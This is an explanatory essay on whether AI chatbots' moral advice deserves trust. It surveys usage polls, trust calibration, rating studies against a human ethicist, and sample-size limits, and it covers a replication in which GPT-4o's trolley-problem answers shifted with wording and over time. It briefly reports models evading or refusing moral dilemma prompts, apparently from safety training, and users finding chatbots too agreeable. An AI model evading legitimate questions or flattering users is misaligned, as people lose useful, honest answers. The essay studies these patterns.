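# Checking the reliability of AI moral advice over time

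## What it means to trust AI moral advice to the right degree

Moral advice is an answer to a question about what someone ought to do, or about whether an act is right or wrong. People have long sought it from relatives, friends and clergy, and they now also seek it from AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The questions can be small. Suppose a man has promised to sell his laptop to his uncle for £200. Before the uncle collects it, a stranger offers £300. The man asks a chatbot whether he may take the better offer. The chatbot replies that he should keep his promise, or at least ask his uncle to release him from it.

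That seems sensible, but the man needs some justification for acting on it. He could judge the reasons in the reply for himself: he gave his word, the uncle may already have turned down another machine, and £100 is a small sum compared with a family quarrel. If the reasons persuade him, he needs to know very little about the chatbot, much as a reader can accept a proof without knowing who wrote it. But people often ask for advice because they are unsure how to weigh the reasons, and even a careful reader may not notice that the reply has left out a consideration. To that extent the man is relying on the chatbot as well as on its argument, and he needs some evidence that it is reliable. In some studies, readers rated AI moral advice at least as highly as an expert ethicist's. This is some evidence, but it concerns other people's questions and, in most cases, a model that the provider has since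 replaced.

### How many people ask

Pollsters have mostly counted requests for personal advice, which only partly overlaps with moral advice. Someone who asks whether to leave a dull job is asking a personal question, but it may have no moral side. Few people would use the word "personal" for the moral question of whether to report a colleague's false expenses claim.

Opinium surveyed 2,000 British adults for the Social Market Foundation, a London think tank, which released the results on 22 October 2026 with a briefing called *The Imitation Game*. According to Christian Daily International's *AI beats family, friends for personal advice among many users* (2026), 21% of the adults, and 42% of those in Generation Z, used chatbots for personal guidance. Of everyone who used AI this way, 54% found it more helpful than their family and friends, and another 30% found the two equally helpful.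 They could have found the advice helpful because it was wise, or because it was quick or comforting.

Gallup's figure for young people is higher. Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reported in November that 68% had asked AI for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. The 68% covers advice of any kind, so it presumably includes practical questions as well as moral ones. It also doesn't show that they ask regularly, since nearly half of the young people in the United States, Britain and Canada had used AI no more than a few times in the past month, if at all.

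In July 2025, 18% of 2,189 British adults aged 16 to 75 said they had ever used AI for advice about personal problems, according to Ipsos' *Public opinion towards AI* (2025). The 21% of October 2026 is only weak evidence of growth, because the gap is three points and the two pollsters worded their questions differently. AdviceUK's *Trusted Advice When It Matters* (2026) reports a higher figure for a different category. In its September 2026 poll, 35% of UK adults had used an AI tool for advice or information on a problem such as money, benefits, housing or the law.

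None of these figures is for moral questions alone, which turn up in every category. For example, someone who asks whether to tell the benefits office about a cash job is asking about both benefits and honesty. The number of people who ask chatbots for moral advice is therefore unknown, but the polls show that a large minority of British adults bring chatbots the sort of problem in which moral questions arise.

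### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Trust is an attitude. The man with the laptop trusts the chatbot if he expects it to serve him well when he is unsure of the outcome and has something to lose. Reliance is an action, such as turning the stranger down because of the chatbot's reply. Trustworthiness is the degree to which the adviser deserves his reliance for a given kind of question. He may trust the chatbot and never act on its advice, or rely on a source he doubts.

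The second case seems to be common. Autonomy's *Me, myself and AI* (2025), a British report on people aged 18 to 24, covers AI companions, chatbots that people use for company and conversation. Two in five had used one for emotional advice or therapeutic support, but only one in four trusted theirs "completely" or "quite a bit", so some appear to have sought advice from a companion they did not much trust.

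One explanation is that reliance also depends on what else is available. In the AdviceUK poll, 71% of adults said they would trust a free, independent human adviser over an AI tool. AdviceUK represents human advice services and has an interest in that answer, but its other figures help explain why people might still use a chatbot, which answers in seconds. Among those who had sought free independent advice, 31% had failed to get help, were still waiting, or had waited more than a month on at least one issue.

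Surveys of attitudes therefore cannot replace measurements of what people do. Kim (2026) reported a survey that comes closer to measuring reliance in *I Like You Better Than People*, an article for the South Korean outlet iNews24. Of 1,110 Generation Z job seekers, 70% had confided a worry to a generative AI system, and 76% of those said they had acted on its advice, or a little over half of the whole group. Even this probably overstates reliance, since it includes anyone who would have done the same thing without asking.

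### Calibration

The idea of a right degree of trust comes from human factors research, which studies how people work with machines such as autopilots and alarms. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines calibration as the match between a person's trust in an automated system and what the system can do. For advice, it is more useful to define trust calibration as the match between the adviser's trustworthiness and how much people rely on the adviser, because the good or harm comes from people's reliance.

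A person overtrusts an AI when they rely on it more than its trustworthiness justifies. Imagine that the man gets several sound replies about promises and small debts. Because of them, he follows the chatbot's advice to move his mother into a care home, though he described her situation in only four lines. Undertrust is the opposite error. A woman who once caught a chatbot inventing a train time might dismiss its suggestion that she owes her sister an apology, even though the suggestion is good and unrelated to the earlier mistake.

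Real cases are harder to classify than invented ones. *Five million Brits harmed by wrong AI advice* (2026), a press release from the price comparison company Uswitch, reports a July 2026 Opinium survey of 837 UK adults who had turned to AI for advice. Of these, 23% said a chatbot had ever given them wrong advice that caused a real problem, and 21% of that group, or roughly 40 people, named a damaged relationship. Some of them surely trusted the chatbot too much, but a bad outcome alone does not prove this, because even an adviser that is right nineteen times out of twenty will sometimes mislead a person who relies on it to the right degree. Undertrust is even harder to find in a survey, because people rarely learn that the advice they ignored was good.

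Lee and See added two refinements, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. It is low when a large change in capability leads to only a small change in trust. A person's trust has functional specificity if it differs between the parts or tasks of a system, and temporal specificity if it changes as the system changes from one occasion to another.

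A user's trust can match a chatbot's average reliability and still be wrong for particular topics. Suppose a chatbot gives good advice on 90% of questions about promises and 50% of questions about caring for an elderly parent. A user who asks about both equally often and accepts 70% of the answers on each matches the chatbot's average, but she trusts it too little about promises and too much about her parent. Her trust therefore lacks functional specificity. Now suppose the provider changes the model and the figure for promises falls to 60%. Another user, who had been accepting 90% of the answers about promises, now accepts 85%. His trust has poor resolution because it fell by only five points when the chatbot's reliability fell by thirty. If he had not adjusted at all, his trust would also have lacked temporal specificity.

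A user who accepts the same percentage of answers as are good may still accept the wrong ones. If nine in ten are good, she should ideally reject the bad one, which requires some sense of when a particular reply is weak. A few users may have this sense. The Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) at Elon University surveyed 1,000 American adults who use chatbots for social, emotional or personal purposes, and more than a third said their bot agrees with them too much, though they may not discount its agreement as a result.

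A question about trust in AI in general will miss most of this. In the survey behind the Oxford Internet Institute's *UK adults increasingly seek emotional support and companionship from AI*, two thirds of respondents trusted language models for information about health. That result is more useful because it concerns one kind of task, but it doesn't show what the same people would think of a chatbot's view on the laptop.

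The numbers above also depend on knowing when the alarm or adviser was right, which is easy to establish for an alarm and hard for a moral adviser. An engineer can count how often a smoke alarm missed a fire, but somebody has to decide which advice was good before we can say that a chatbot gave good advice on 90% of questions about promises.

### Reliability and validity

People easily confuse reliability with validity. A measurement or an adviser is reliable if it gives the same result when nothing relevant has changed. A test is valid if it measures what its makers say it measures. A bathroom scale that always reads five kilos too high is reliable, because it shows the same figure each time someone steps on it within a minute, but it isn't a valid measure of body weight, because the figure is wrong.

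A chatbot could be like the scale. If it told the man to take the stranger's money on every one of a hundred attempts, it would be perfectly reliable but, on most people's view of promises, wrong every time. So consistency alone cannot establish that advice is good. Inconsistency does count against it, however. If the chatbot favours the uncle on Monday and the stranger on Tuesday, and nothing relevant has changed, then at least one reply was mistaken, unless the case is so evenly balanced that either choice is acceptable. If the uncle has bought another laptop in the meantime, that is a relevant change, and the advice ought to change too.

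Both properties also apply to the tests that researchers use on chatbots. If two panels score the same replies for moral quality and give nearly the same marks, the scoring is reliable. It is still not a valid test of moral quality if both panels were rewarding a warm tone and tidy paragraphs.

The comparison with a scale has a limit, because ethics has no agreed standard to test advice against. If a scale reads fifteen kilos with a ten-kilo weight on it, its owner can subtract five from every later reading, so a known and steady error does little harm. The same would be true of a chatbot that favoured the user's side by a known amount, but finding that amount is much harder than correcting for it.

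### Why the same chatbot may be a different system next month

The scale is at least the same object each morning, but a chatbot may not be, because of how it works.

The core of an AI adviser is a language model, an AI system that produces text. Given a passage, the model assigns a probability to each word or piece of a word that could come next. Software selects one, adds it to the passage and repeats the process until the reply is complete. The starting passage, called the prompt, contains the user's question and usually also the earlier conversation and instructions from the provider that the user does not see.

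The software often selects the next piece of text by random sampling. It draws from the likely candidates in proportion to their probabilities and does not always take the top one, so the same prompt can lead to different replies. If 80% of replies to the laptop question favour the uncle and 20% favour the stranger, two people who send identical prompts to the same model have a 32% chance (2 × 0.8 × 0.2) of getting opposite verdicts.

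Other differences do come from a change in the system. Providers replace their models every few months or faster, and a product name such as "ChatGPT" covers whichever model the provider is running that day. Providers also offer software developers snapshots, which are dated versions of a model that the provider says are fixed. Even a snapshot reaches the user through a serving layer, the software around the model. This layer can include filters that block some replies, and routing that sends easy questions to a cheaper model and hard ones to a stronger one. The provider can change any part of this layer without changing the snapshot, and the screen may look the same afterwards.

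So if the man's sister asks "the same chatbot" the same question a month later and gets the opposite answer, she can't tell from the two replies why they differ. The cause may be random variation, a new model, or a change to the hidden instructions in the prompt. A researcher can rule out some of these explanations by using a dated snapshot through the provider's programming interface, but she is then testing something slightly different from the app on the man's phone.

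## What a single study can show about AI moral advice

Several studies of whether chatbots give good moral advice have had encouraging results, but each tested only one or two models on 50 questions or fewer. These results may not show whether someone can rely on a newer model for a question of their own.

### Comparisons with human advisers

Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025), in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, compared advice from GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, with advice from Kwame Anthony Appiah, a philosopher who answers readers' letters in the New York Times column "The Ethicist". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people in the United States rated advice on 50 dilemmas without being told that some of it came from an AI. They rated GPT-4o's advice as more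 morally correct, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate than Appiah's, but their ratings for nuance did not differ significantly.

In a separate study, Dillion and colleagues asked 501 American adults to rate moral explanations from an older model, GPT-3.5-turbo, and from other participants. The model's explanations were again rated higher, but the differences were small. With hundreds of raters, even a slight difference can be statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce it.

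An earlier study, *Can AI Provide Ethical Advice?* (Terwiesch and Meincke, 2023), found roughly a tie between advice from GPT-4 and advice from Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes "The Ethicist." It used 20 dilemmas that the column had published between May and August 2023. One came from a man who had hidden a trust fund worth $25,000 a month from his spouse, and another from a woman who had resold Taylor Swift tickets at a large markup. The researchers asked a March 2023 snapshot of GPT-4 for a single answer to each dilemma. They gave it a sample of Appiah's writing to imitate and adjusted the prompt until its answers matched his in length and layout. Some raters scored one reply at a time for usefulness, from 1 to 7, while others saw both replies and picked the more useful one.

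| Raters | Average score, Appiah | Average score, GPT-4 | Times raters chose GPT-4's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online participants | 5.05 | 5.06 | 311 of 517 (60%) |
| MBA students | 4.27 | 4.21 | 135 of 263 (51%) |
| Academics and clergy | 4.94 | 4.92 | 61 of 110 (55%) |

*Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) is a fuller analysis of the same data. Across all three groups, GPT-4 scored higher than Appiah by d = 0.08 (95% confidence interval −0.16 to 0.30). Cohen's d is the gap between two averages divided by the spread of the scores, and researchers usually call 0.2 small. The interval rules out a lead for Appiah of more than about a quarter of a point on the seven-point scale. This is good evidence that the readers as a whole found the two about equally useful.

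The evidence from the experts is much weaker, because only about a dozen of them chose between replies. The confidence interval for how often they chose GPT-4's reply runs from about a third of the time to three quarters, so the result doesn't show that experts see no difference.

GPT-4o may have done better than GPT-4 because it was a better model, or because it had seen some of the letters together with Appiah's replies. Meincke and colleagues point out that GPT-4o's training data overlap in time with some of the columns Dillion's team used. Terwiesch and Meincke avoided this problem by choosing letters published after OpenAI had frozen the model snapshot.

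Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-4's moral explanations with those of undergraduates in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*. They asked 68 students on an introductory philosophy course to explain in a few sentences why each of ten acts was or wasn't wrong, and kept the best explanation for each act. The acts included robbing a man at gunpoint and wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. They asked GPT-4 the same question and kept its first answer each time. Then 286 American adults compared the ten pairs of answers. Almost all of them believed that people had written every answer. The adults preferred GPT-4's answers on seven qualities, including intelligence, fairness and trustworthiness, and showed no significant preference on compassion, emotion or bias.

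The overall effect size was r = 0.64, which is large by the usual convention. But this r is the test statistic, 10.88, divided by the square root of the number of raters, and it mostly reflects how consistently the raters leaned towards GPT-4 and, to a lesser extent, how far they leaned. On a scale where 0 means no overall preference and 10 means preferring GPT-4's passage in all ten pairs, the median rater scored 1.4. The task was also quite different from giving advice, since few people need help understanding why armed robbery is wrong.

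### Whether approval tracks quality

These studies all measured what readers thought of the advice, and readers can approve of advice for reasons that have little to do with how good it is.

One such reason is style. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), a published reply to Aharoni and colleagues, attributes GPT-4's apparent superiority to its language. The original data show signs of this. GPT-4's passages were on average 25% longer than the students', even though Aharoni and colleagues had capped the length of GPT-4's. When the raters later learned that a computer had written half of the passages, 70% named word choice as a difference and 70% named length, though they may have noticed these differences only after being told. In Dillion's study, GPT-4o used more moral and more positive words than Appiah did, which could explain part of its lead.

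Style probably isn't the whole explanation. Terwiesch and Meincke had GPT-4 copy Appiah's manner and length, and their readers still found its advice as useful as his. Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) tested this more directly in *A moral Turing test*, although with two GPT-3.5 models, which are older than GPT-4. They collected justifications for 60 scenarios from people and from the models, then asked 153 other people whether they agreed with the justifications. In dilemmas where someone must harm another person directly, they agreed more often with the AI justifications than with the human ones, although the difference was not statistically significant for the older model. Length, typos and first-person pronouns predicted whether readers thought an AI had written a passage, but did not directly predict whether they agreed with it.

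Terwiesch himself thinks that quality and delivery are hard to separate. In Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*, he said that someone skilled at persuasion can also persuade people that their ethical advice is good. In the same article, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected to using crowd workers as raters. He thought it "wrongheaded" to assume that people who read a dilemma casually would judge it more reliably than Appiah, who had thought about it at length.

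Marcus is right about the general danger, but his objection applies less to the experts in the Wharton study. They spent a median of 39 minutes comparing replies, or about four minutes on each dilemma, and they didn't favour Appiah either. Since there were so few of them, this answers his objection only partly at best.

Careful readers also have trouble noticing omissions. In its reply to the man with the trust fund, GPT-4 made the important point that his spouse, a doctor with long hours, might have chosen to work less if they had known about the money. If GPT-4 had left this out, the reply would have read just as smoothly, and a rater who hadn't thought of it would have had no reason to lower the score. Ratings therefore work best for faults that appear in the text, such as rudeness or a bad argument.

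Good advice can also get a low average score. Terwiesch and Meincke acknowledge that some valuable advice is controversial, and that a reply half the readers love and half hate will score worse than a bland one. They add that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on human feedback, which probably made it more agreeable and may have raised its scores.

Even if an AI's advice beat an expert's in a fair comparison, some doubt would remain, because experts aren't always good advisers. Scientific American's *Please Don't Take Moral Advice from ChatGPT* describes experiments in which people learned a word search game. Those who got advice from top scorers did no better than those who got it from low scorers. The researchers could test the game advice by counting the words each player found, but nobody measured similar results for the people who wrote to Appiah. Because the letters were anonymous, Terwiesch and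 Meincke also couldn't ask the writers what they thought of the advice.

### From the study to the next question

Suppose, all the same, that the ratings did measure quality. To rely on his own chatbot because of one of these studies, the man with the laptop would still have to assume that:

- the dilemmas in the study were enough like his question, and there were enough of them;
- his way of asking leads to advice as good as the researchers' prompt did;
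- the model behind his chatbot gives advice at least as good as the model in the study;
- nothing else about the system has changed for the worse since the date of the test.

Each assumption could be true, but all are open to some doubt. People who write to a newspaper usually set out their problem with care, and editors choose which letters to print. Someone who types two lines into a phone during an argument gives the chatbot much less information. Terwiesch and Meincke similarly warn, when discussing their own results, that advice in a newspaper column differs from advice in real life.

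The prompts were unusual too. Few people paste in a sample of a philosopher's prose before asking about a laptop, or tell the chatbot to keep its answer under 600 characters, as Aharoni's team did. Both teams also kept only one answer to each question, and another user who sent the same letter could, by chance, have received a worse one.

### How many good answers are enough

The number of dilemmas matters more than it may seem. Suppose a panel with perfect judgment read 50 answers from a chatbot and found nothing wrong with any of them. That would be a better result than any of these studies reported, since they compared average ratings and did not count bad answers. The chatbot might still give bad advice on other dilemmas, and the panel's result would not show exactly how often.

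Call the true rate of bad answers *p*. The chance that one answer is good is then 1 − *p*, and the chance that 50 independent answers are all good is (1 − *p*)^50. If 2% of the chatbot's answers are bad, this comes to 36%, so a clean result would be no surprise. As *p* rises, a clean result becomes less likely. To find the highest rate that the result leaves open at 95% confidence, we look for the *p* at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

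(1 − *p*)^50 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.058

The panel can therefore rule out a bad-answer rate above 5.8%, but not a rate of 5%. The same calculation works for other numbers of cases.

| Answers checked, all of them good | Highest bad-answer rate still possible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The first three rows match the numbers of questions that Aharoni's, Terwiesch's and Dillion's teams used. For larger samples, the limit is close to 3 divided by the number of cases, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases with no bad answers. One bad answer in the sample of 50 would raise the limit from 5.8% to about 9%.

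Whether a 5.8% rate of bad answers is too high depends on the use. One person with a minor question might accept it. But if a million people asked one question each, they would get 58,000 bad answers, compared with 1,000 at a rate of 0.1%. The harm also varies, from poor advice about concert tickets to advice that could end a marriage, and a small sample may contain no questions as serious as the second kind.

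Adding raters doesn't make up for having few answers to rate. With 900 raters, Dillion's study could establish quite precisely what Americans thought of the answers, but it covered only 50 of them. A high average can also hide a bad answer. If 49 replies score 6 out of 7 and the last scores 1, the average is 5.9. An adviser who scores 5.5 every time has a lower average but would have served the person with the fiftieth question better.

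The calculation is also optimistic, because it assumes that the cases are independent and representative. The cases aren't independent if a model tends to handle a whole topic well or badly. In the extreme case, where 50 dilemmas fall into ten topics and the model gets each topic entirely right or entirely wrong, the panel has in effect checked only ten cases, and the limit goes back up to 26%. If the cases aren't representative, the limit applies only to questions like those in the sample. A woman deciding whether to trust the chatbot's view on moving her father into a care home would not learn much from three thousand good answers to letters about etiquette.

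### A replication with different wording

The assumptions about the prompt and the model are easier to test because a researcher can repeat a study and change one thing at a time. Johannes Himmelreich did this in March 2026 with a study that had appeared three months earlier.

The original study used two thought experiments. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pulls a lever that diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In the footbridge dilemma, the only way to save the five is to push a large man off a bridge into the trolley's path. Utilitarians hold that the right act is the one with the best overall consequences, so they usually approve of both acts. Many other people accept pulling the lever but not pushing the man, often because they think he has a right not to be used in this way.

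In *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025) asked whether newer models lean further towards the utilitarian answer. They compared a snapshot of GPT-4o from August 2024 with o1-mini, a "reasoning" model from September 2024 that works through intermediate steps before it answers. The trolley prompt began "You know the Trolley Problem. Should I pull the lever?" and required a yes or no and the number of deaths. They sent each prompt to each model 1,000 times.

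On the trolley problem, GPT-4o answered "yes" 41.5% of the time and o1-mini 99.2%. On the footbridge problem, GPT-4o never answered "yes", while o1-mini did so 40.1% of the time and refused to answer another 33.1%. Pfeffer and colleagues described this as a "utilitarian turn". They acknowledged that they tested only one wording and that any such test shows only how a chatbot answers at one moment.

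Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, first sent the same prompts 1,000 times each to four OpenAI models: the same GPT-4o snapshot, the non-reasoning GPT-4o-mini, and the reasoning models o3-mini and the larger o3. He used o3-mini because it was the closest successor to o1-mini, which OpenAI had retired. Both reasoning models still answered "yes" more often than GPT-4o, so the broad pattern held.

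He then tried four versions of each prompt, with 100 calls per model for each version. The first was the original. The second swapped "Yes or No" for "No or Yes". The third described the scenario in full where the original only named it. The fourth asked whether it was "morally permissible" to pull the lever, where the original asked "Should I?" These are the shares of "yes" answers on the trolley problem:

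| Model | Original | Order swapped | Scenario described | "Morally permissible" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 88% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 14% | 14% | 100% | 99% |
| o3 | 86% | 94% | 94% | 97% |
| o3-mini | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With 100 calls, the margin of error is at most ten percentage points either way, so chance can't explain a jump from 14% to 99% or 100%. Under the original wording, GPT-4o mostly avoided the question. It gave no clear answer 48% of the time, refused outright in 21% of calls, and said "no" in 17% and "yes" in 14%. Under the other two wordings it did answer, and it almost always gave the utilitarian answer. GPT-4o-mini, which isn't a reasoning model either, did so under the original wording as well. The trolley results therefore don't support the claim that reasoning made the models more utilitarian, and at most it made them more willing to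 answer.

Himmelreich thinks GPT-4o gave evasive answers because the phrase "Should I?" triggered its safety training. The fourth wording fits this explanation, but the third fits it less well. By his account, the third wording replaced only the opening sentence, which would leave "Should I pull the lever?" in place, yet GPT-4o still said "yes" every time. Perhaps the model gave evasive answers only when the prompt both asked for advice and left the case undescribed. His experiment can't settle this, because he never made both changes at once and couldn't see the model's internal workings.

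One could also object that "Should I?" and "Is it permissible?" are different questions, since a person may be permitted to do something she has no duty to do. The difference matters most for GPT-4o-mini's answers about the footbridge. It said "yes" 7% of the time when asked whether the user should push the man and 92% of the time when asked whether pushing was permissible. Someone could consistently hold both views, but the model also answered "yes" to a version of the trolley prompt that reversed the meanings of "yes" and "no", so some of its answers may not express a view. The objection also doesn't explain the original trolley result, where describing the scenario was enough to change GPT-4o's answer.

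The footbridge result held up better. GPT-4o never answered "yes" under any wording. When the prompt described the scenario, o3-mini answered "yes" 71% of the time and o3 43%, so these reasoning models did differ from GPT-4o. The original prompt hid most of that difference. Under that wording, o3-mini refused 86% of the time, answered "no" 12% of the time and "yes" 2%. A researcher who dropped the refusals would have concluded that o3-mini opposed pushing the man, even though it usually recommended pushing him when the prompt described the case more fully.

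The results also show that one model's answers are a poor guide to the next model's. On the same footbridge prompt, o1-mini answered "yes" 40.1% of the time, while o3-mini, its closest successor, did so 2% of the time. Most of that difference came from refusals, and a user seeking advice would certainly have noticed it.

These findings have limited implications for ordinary moral advice. Hardly anyone will ever have to decide whether to pull such a lever, and a forced "yes" or "no" leaves out the reasons a person might use to judge the answer. A longer reply to a realistic question could be more or less stable. Pfeffer and colleagues defended the yes-or-no format by arguing that people who seek advice want a clear answer, which is sometimes true.

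### The same prompt nine days later

Himmelreich found the most awkward result by accident, when he sent GPT-4o the original trolley prompt on 5 March for the replication and again on 14 March for the comparison of wordings. The share of "yes" answers fell by more than half between the two dates, although the snapshot, prompt and settings were the same and OpenAI's system reported the same model version both times. The change looks even larger when compared with the 2024 figures, which Pfeffer and colleagues obtained from the same snapshot with the same prompt.

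| When the researchers asked GPT-4o | Calls | "Yes" | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2024 | 1,000 | 41.5% | 1.7% |
| 5 March 2026 | 1,000 | 30.3% | 13.7% |
| 14 March 2026 | 100 | 14% | 21% |

The gap in March is too large to put down to chance. The model's answers vary at random, so percentages will usually differ between batches of calls, especially fairly small ones like this batch of 100. But if the true chance of a "yes" had still been 30.3% on 14 March, 100 calls should have produced about 30 of them, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.303 × 0.697), or 4.6. The actual count of 14 was about 3.5 standard deviations lower. A standard test that also allows for the uncertainty in the first figure gives a probability of less than one in a thousand for such a gap.

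The test assumes that the calls are independent, but Himmelreich cautions that repeated calls to one model are not. If they resemble each other, 100 calls carry less information than 100 independent observations would. The gap would still be significant at the usual 5% level if each batch carried only half the information its size suggests. He also reports that the rates were stable within each session, which makes it less likely that the gap came from a brief fluctuation in the model's behavior.

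It is harder to know what changed, but Himmelreich's best guess is that OpenAI altered the safety filters in its serving layer. The rise in refusals fits this guess. In 2024, 72% of GPT-4o's replies contained a clear "yes" or "no", compared with 31% on 14 March. Among those clear replies, 57% were "yes" in 2024 and 45% on 14 March, but the second group had only 31 replies, so the difference could easily be chance. GPT-4o therefore gave clear verdicts less often, with little sign that the verdicts themselves had changed.

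But other changes to the serving layer could have produced the same figures, and some of the difference from 2024 may come from how the two teams sorted unclear replies, although Himmelreich tried to match the earlier method. Two sessions also can't show whether the rate dropped once and stayed down or varies from day to day. Finding out would have required sending the prompt every day for several weeks.

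OpenAI's programming interface could already return a "system fingerprint" with each reply, a code that identifies the configuration of the servers that produced it. A different code on 5 and 14 March would have been evidence that OpenAI had changed something, but wouldn't have shown which part of the system. Himmelreich didn't record the code and now recommends that researchers save it with every response.

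## How advice can be judged when there is no agreed answer

The 5.8% limit for a chatbot with 50 good answers depends on the panel never mistaking bad moral advice for good. No such panel exists, so testers need some other way to tell good advice from bad.

In *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, Howell (2012) imagined an app that would answer moral questions as readily as Google Maps gives directions. Someone who follows Google Maps to a restaurant finds out on arrival whether the directions were right. If the man with the laptop follows Google Morals and sells to his uncle, he gets £200 and his uncle is happy, but neither outcome proves that he did the right thing.

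### The credentials problem

In 2007 the philosopher Michael Cholbi described what he called the credentials problem, which is that people who need moral advice don't know enough about morality to check it. Those who do know enough have little need of the advice. For example, a man who asks a chatbot what he owes his uncle because he isn't sure can't confirm that its answer is right.

Cholbi (2018), in *Why Moral Expertise Needs Moral Theory*, later connected the problem to what experts are for. Laypeople can't evaluate the evidence for claims about subatomic particles, so they accept these claims largely because physicists make them. Physicists don't have to take each other's word because they can check each other's claims.

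But that is equally true of physics, and few people conclude that they can't tell a physicist from a crank. If the problem is worse in ethics, there must be some way of checking physicists that doesn't work for moral advisers.

Sarah McGrath, a philosopher at Princeton, argues that ethics lacks an independent check. In *Sarah McGrath*, an episode of Pierson and Gibert's bioethics podcast, she gave the example of a phone app that predicts rain in the next half hour. Its owner can check the prediction by stepping outside. Similarly, a customer who knows nothing about making shoes can tell a good cobbler by wearing the shoes. But the moral philosophers Peter Singer, a utilitarian, and Christine Korsgaard, a follower of Kant, have theories that lead them to different answers. To decide which of them is more reliable, a person has to use her own moral judgment, which is what she was unsure of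 in the first place.

Sherman (2014), in *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages*, sets out the argument that McGrath built on this point in 2008. It runs roughly as follows:

1. On hotly contested moral questions, many people disagree with me.
2. My belief amounts to knowledge only if I have more reason to suspect an error in their judgment than in mine.
3. I would have such a reason if I could identify the moral experts and knew that they agreed with me, as a layperson can with global warming.
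4. I can't identify them, because there is no "independent check, one not itself subject to significant controversy", and because long study has not brought philosophers to agree.
5. So I have no more reason to suspect their judgment than my own, and my belief isn't knowledge.

McGrath thinks that moral questions have right answers and that some people may be much better than others at finding them. The difficulty she sees is in identifying those people, and it applies equally to identifying a chatbot that gives good moral advice. The people who most need help may also be misled when they choose an adviser. As Pierson put it to her, someone with poor moral judgment will tend to choose advisers who share his mistakes, because they will seem right to him. Someone with a terrible sense of direction doesn't have this problem when he looks for a guide.

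### Replies to McGrath

Sherman objects to the move from step 4 to step 5. Even if nobody can identify the experts, there can be good reason to think that one side is more likely to be wrong, for example because it has false information, bad arguments or a personal stake. McGrath concedes part of this, accepting that abolitionists had good reason to think that money from the slave trade had skewed their opponents' moral judgment. No independent check shows that money distorts moral views in particular, but money distorts people's views on so many other subjects that the inference is reasonable.

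Someone testing a chatbot may not know whether a woman should move her father into a care home, but can still check whether the chatbot got the fees right and whether it gives the opposite verdict when her brother tells the story. Such checks can expose a bad adviser, but they are less able to show that an adviser is good, because one with accurate facts and no bias could still weigh those facts badly.

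McGrath thinks the difference between ethics and weather forecasting is one of degree. People do get feedback on their moral views, though it is slow and hard to interpret. Unrest in a society, for example, is some evidence that the society is unjust. She also suggests a kind of track record. If a man has often disagreed with a friend about moral questions, and has usually come to agree with her after further thought, he has a reason to give her view extra weight next time. A chatbot's user could keep the same kind of record, but a persuasive chatbot might convince him whether or not it was right, and the provider may replace the model before he has recorded enough disagreements to learn anything.

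The philosopher Dien Ho offers another reply. Quantum mechanics and general relativity are incompatible, yet nobody concludes that there are no expert physicists, so disagreement between moral theories shouldn't rule out moral experts either. Cholbi answers that rival scientific theories can coexist when they predict the same observations, whereas people consult a moral adviser when the verdict on a particular case is in dispute. His answer works for contested questions, but many everyday questions are less contested. Singer and Korsgaard would probably both tell the man to keep his word about the laptop, and agreement between people with such different theories is some evidence that the advice is right.

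The problem may also look worse than it is because philosophers have focused on overall verdicts. Jones and Schroeter (2016), in *Moral Expertise*, reject that emphasis. For example, an adviser might be very good at noticing that a plan betrays a confidence, but no better than anyone else at deciding whether to go ahead. *Beyond All‐or‐Nothing Approaches to Moral Expertise* argues further that people who understand moral problems better are also, other things being equal, better judges of them. *An Empirical Perspective on Moral Expertise* covers 4,087 philosophers in 96 countries, the vast majority of whom believe in moral expertise and think that philosophical training helps people acquire it. However, philosophers are not neutral on this question, and they disagree about what the expertise consists of.

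### Substitutes for an answer key

Researchers who test language models usually need something to score the answers against. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 evaluation papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that most compared models' answers with a "ground truth", although reasonable people disagree too much about morality for there to be a definitive one.

Cases that nearly everyone judges the same way come closest to providing an agreed standard. If a chatbot tells a carer that she may take £50 from a patient's purse, it is a bad adviser by any serious moral theory. We learn much less from a correct answer because, as Cholbi notes, almost everyone already knows that there is a presumption against deceiving people and in favour of keeping promises. A chatbot could get all such cases right and still be useless on the questions people want help with.

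Near-universal agreement can also be wrong. McGrath points out that when a wrong practice is widespread, many otherwise good people take part in it, and their participation looks like evidence that it is acceptable. She thinks Jeremy Bentham was ahead of his time about animals and John Stuart Mill about women. A test that treated their contemporaries' opinions as the correct answers would have given both men lower scores for these views.

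Agreement with the public has weaknesses as a test of moral advice. Sherman had tentatively seen nothing inherently wrong with human cloning, but a large majority of Americans in a 2014 Gallup poll thought it was wrong. If he treated everyone's moral judgment as equal to his own, he would have to become highly confident that they were right. Public opinion also changes. American opinion about same-sex couples shifted rapidly in the 1990s, so a model that matched the majority at the start of the decade would have scored worse by the end, even if the model stayed the same. A model can also match people's verdicts by predicting what they will say, which Kilov, Hendy and colleagues distinguish from moral competence in *Discerning What Matters*.

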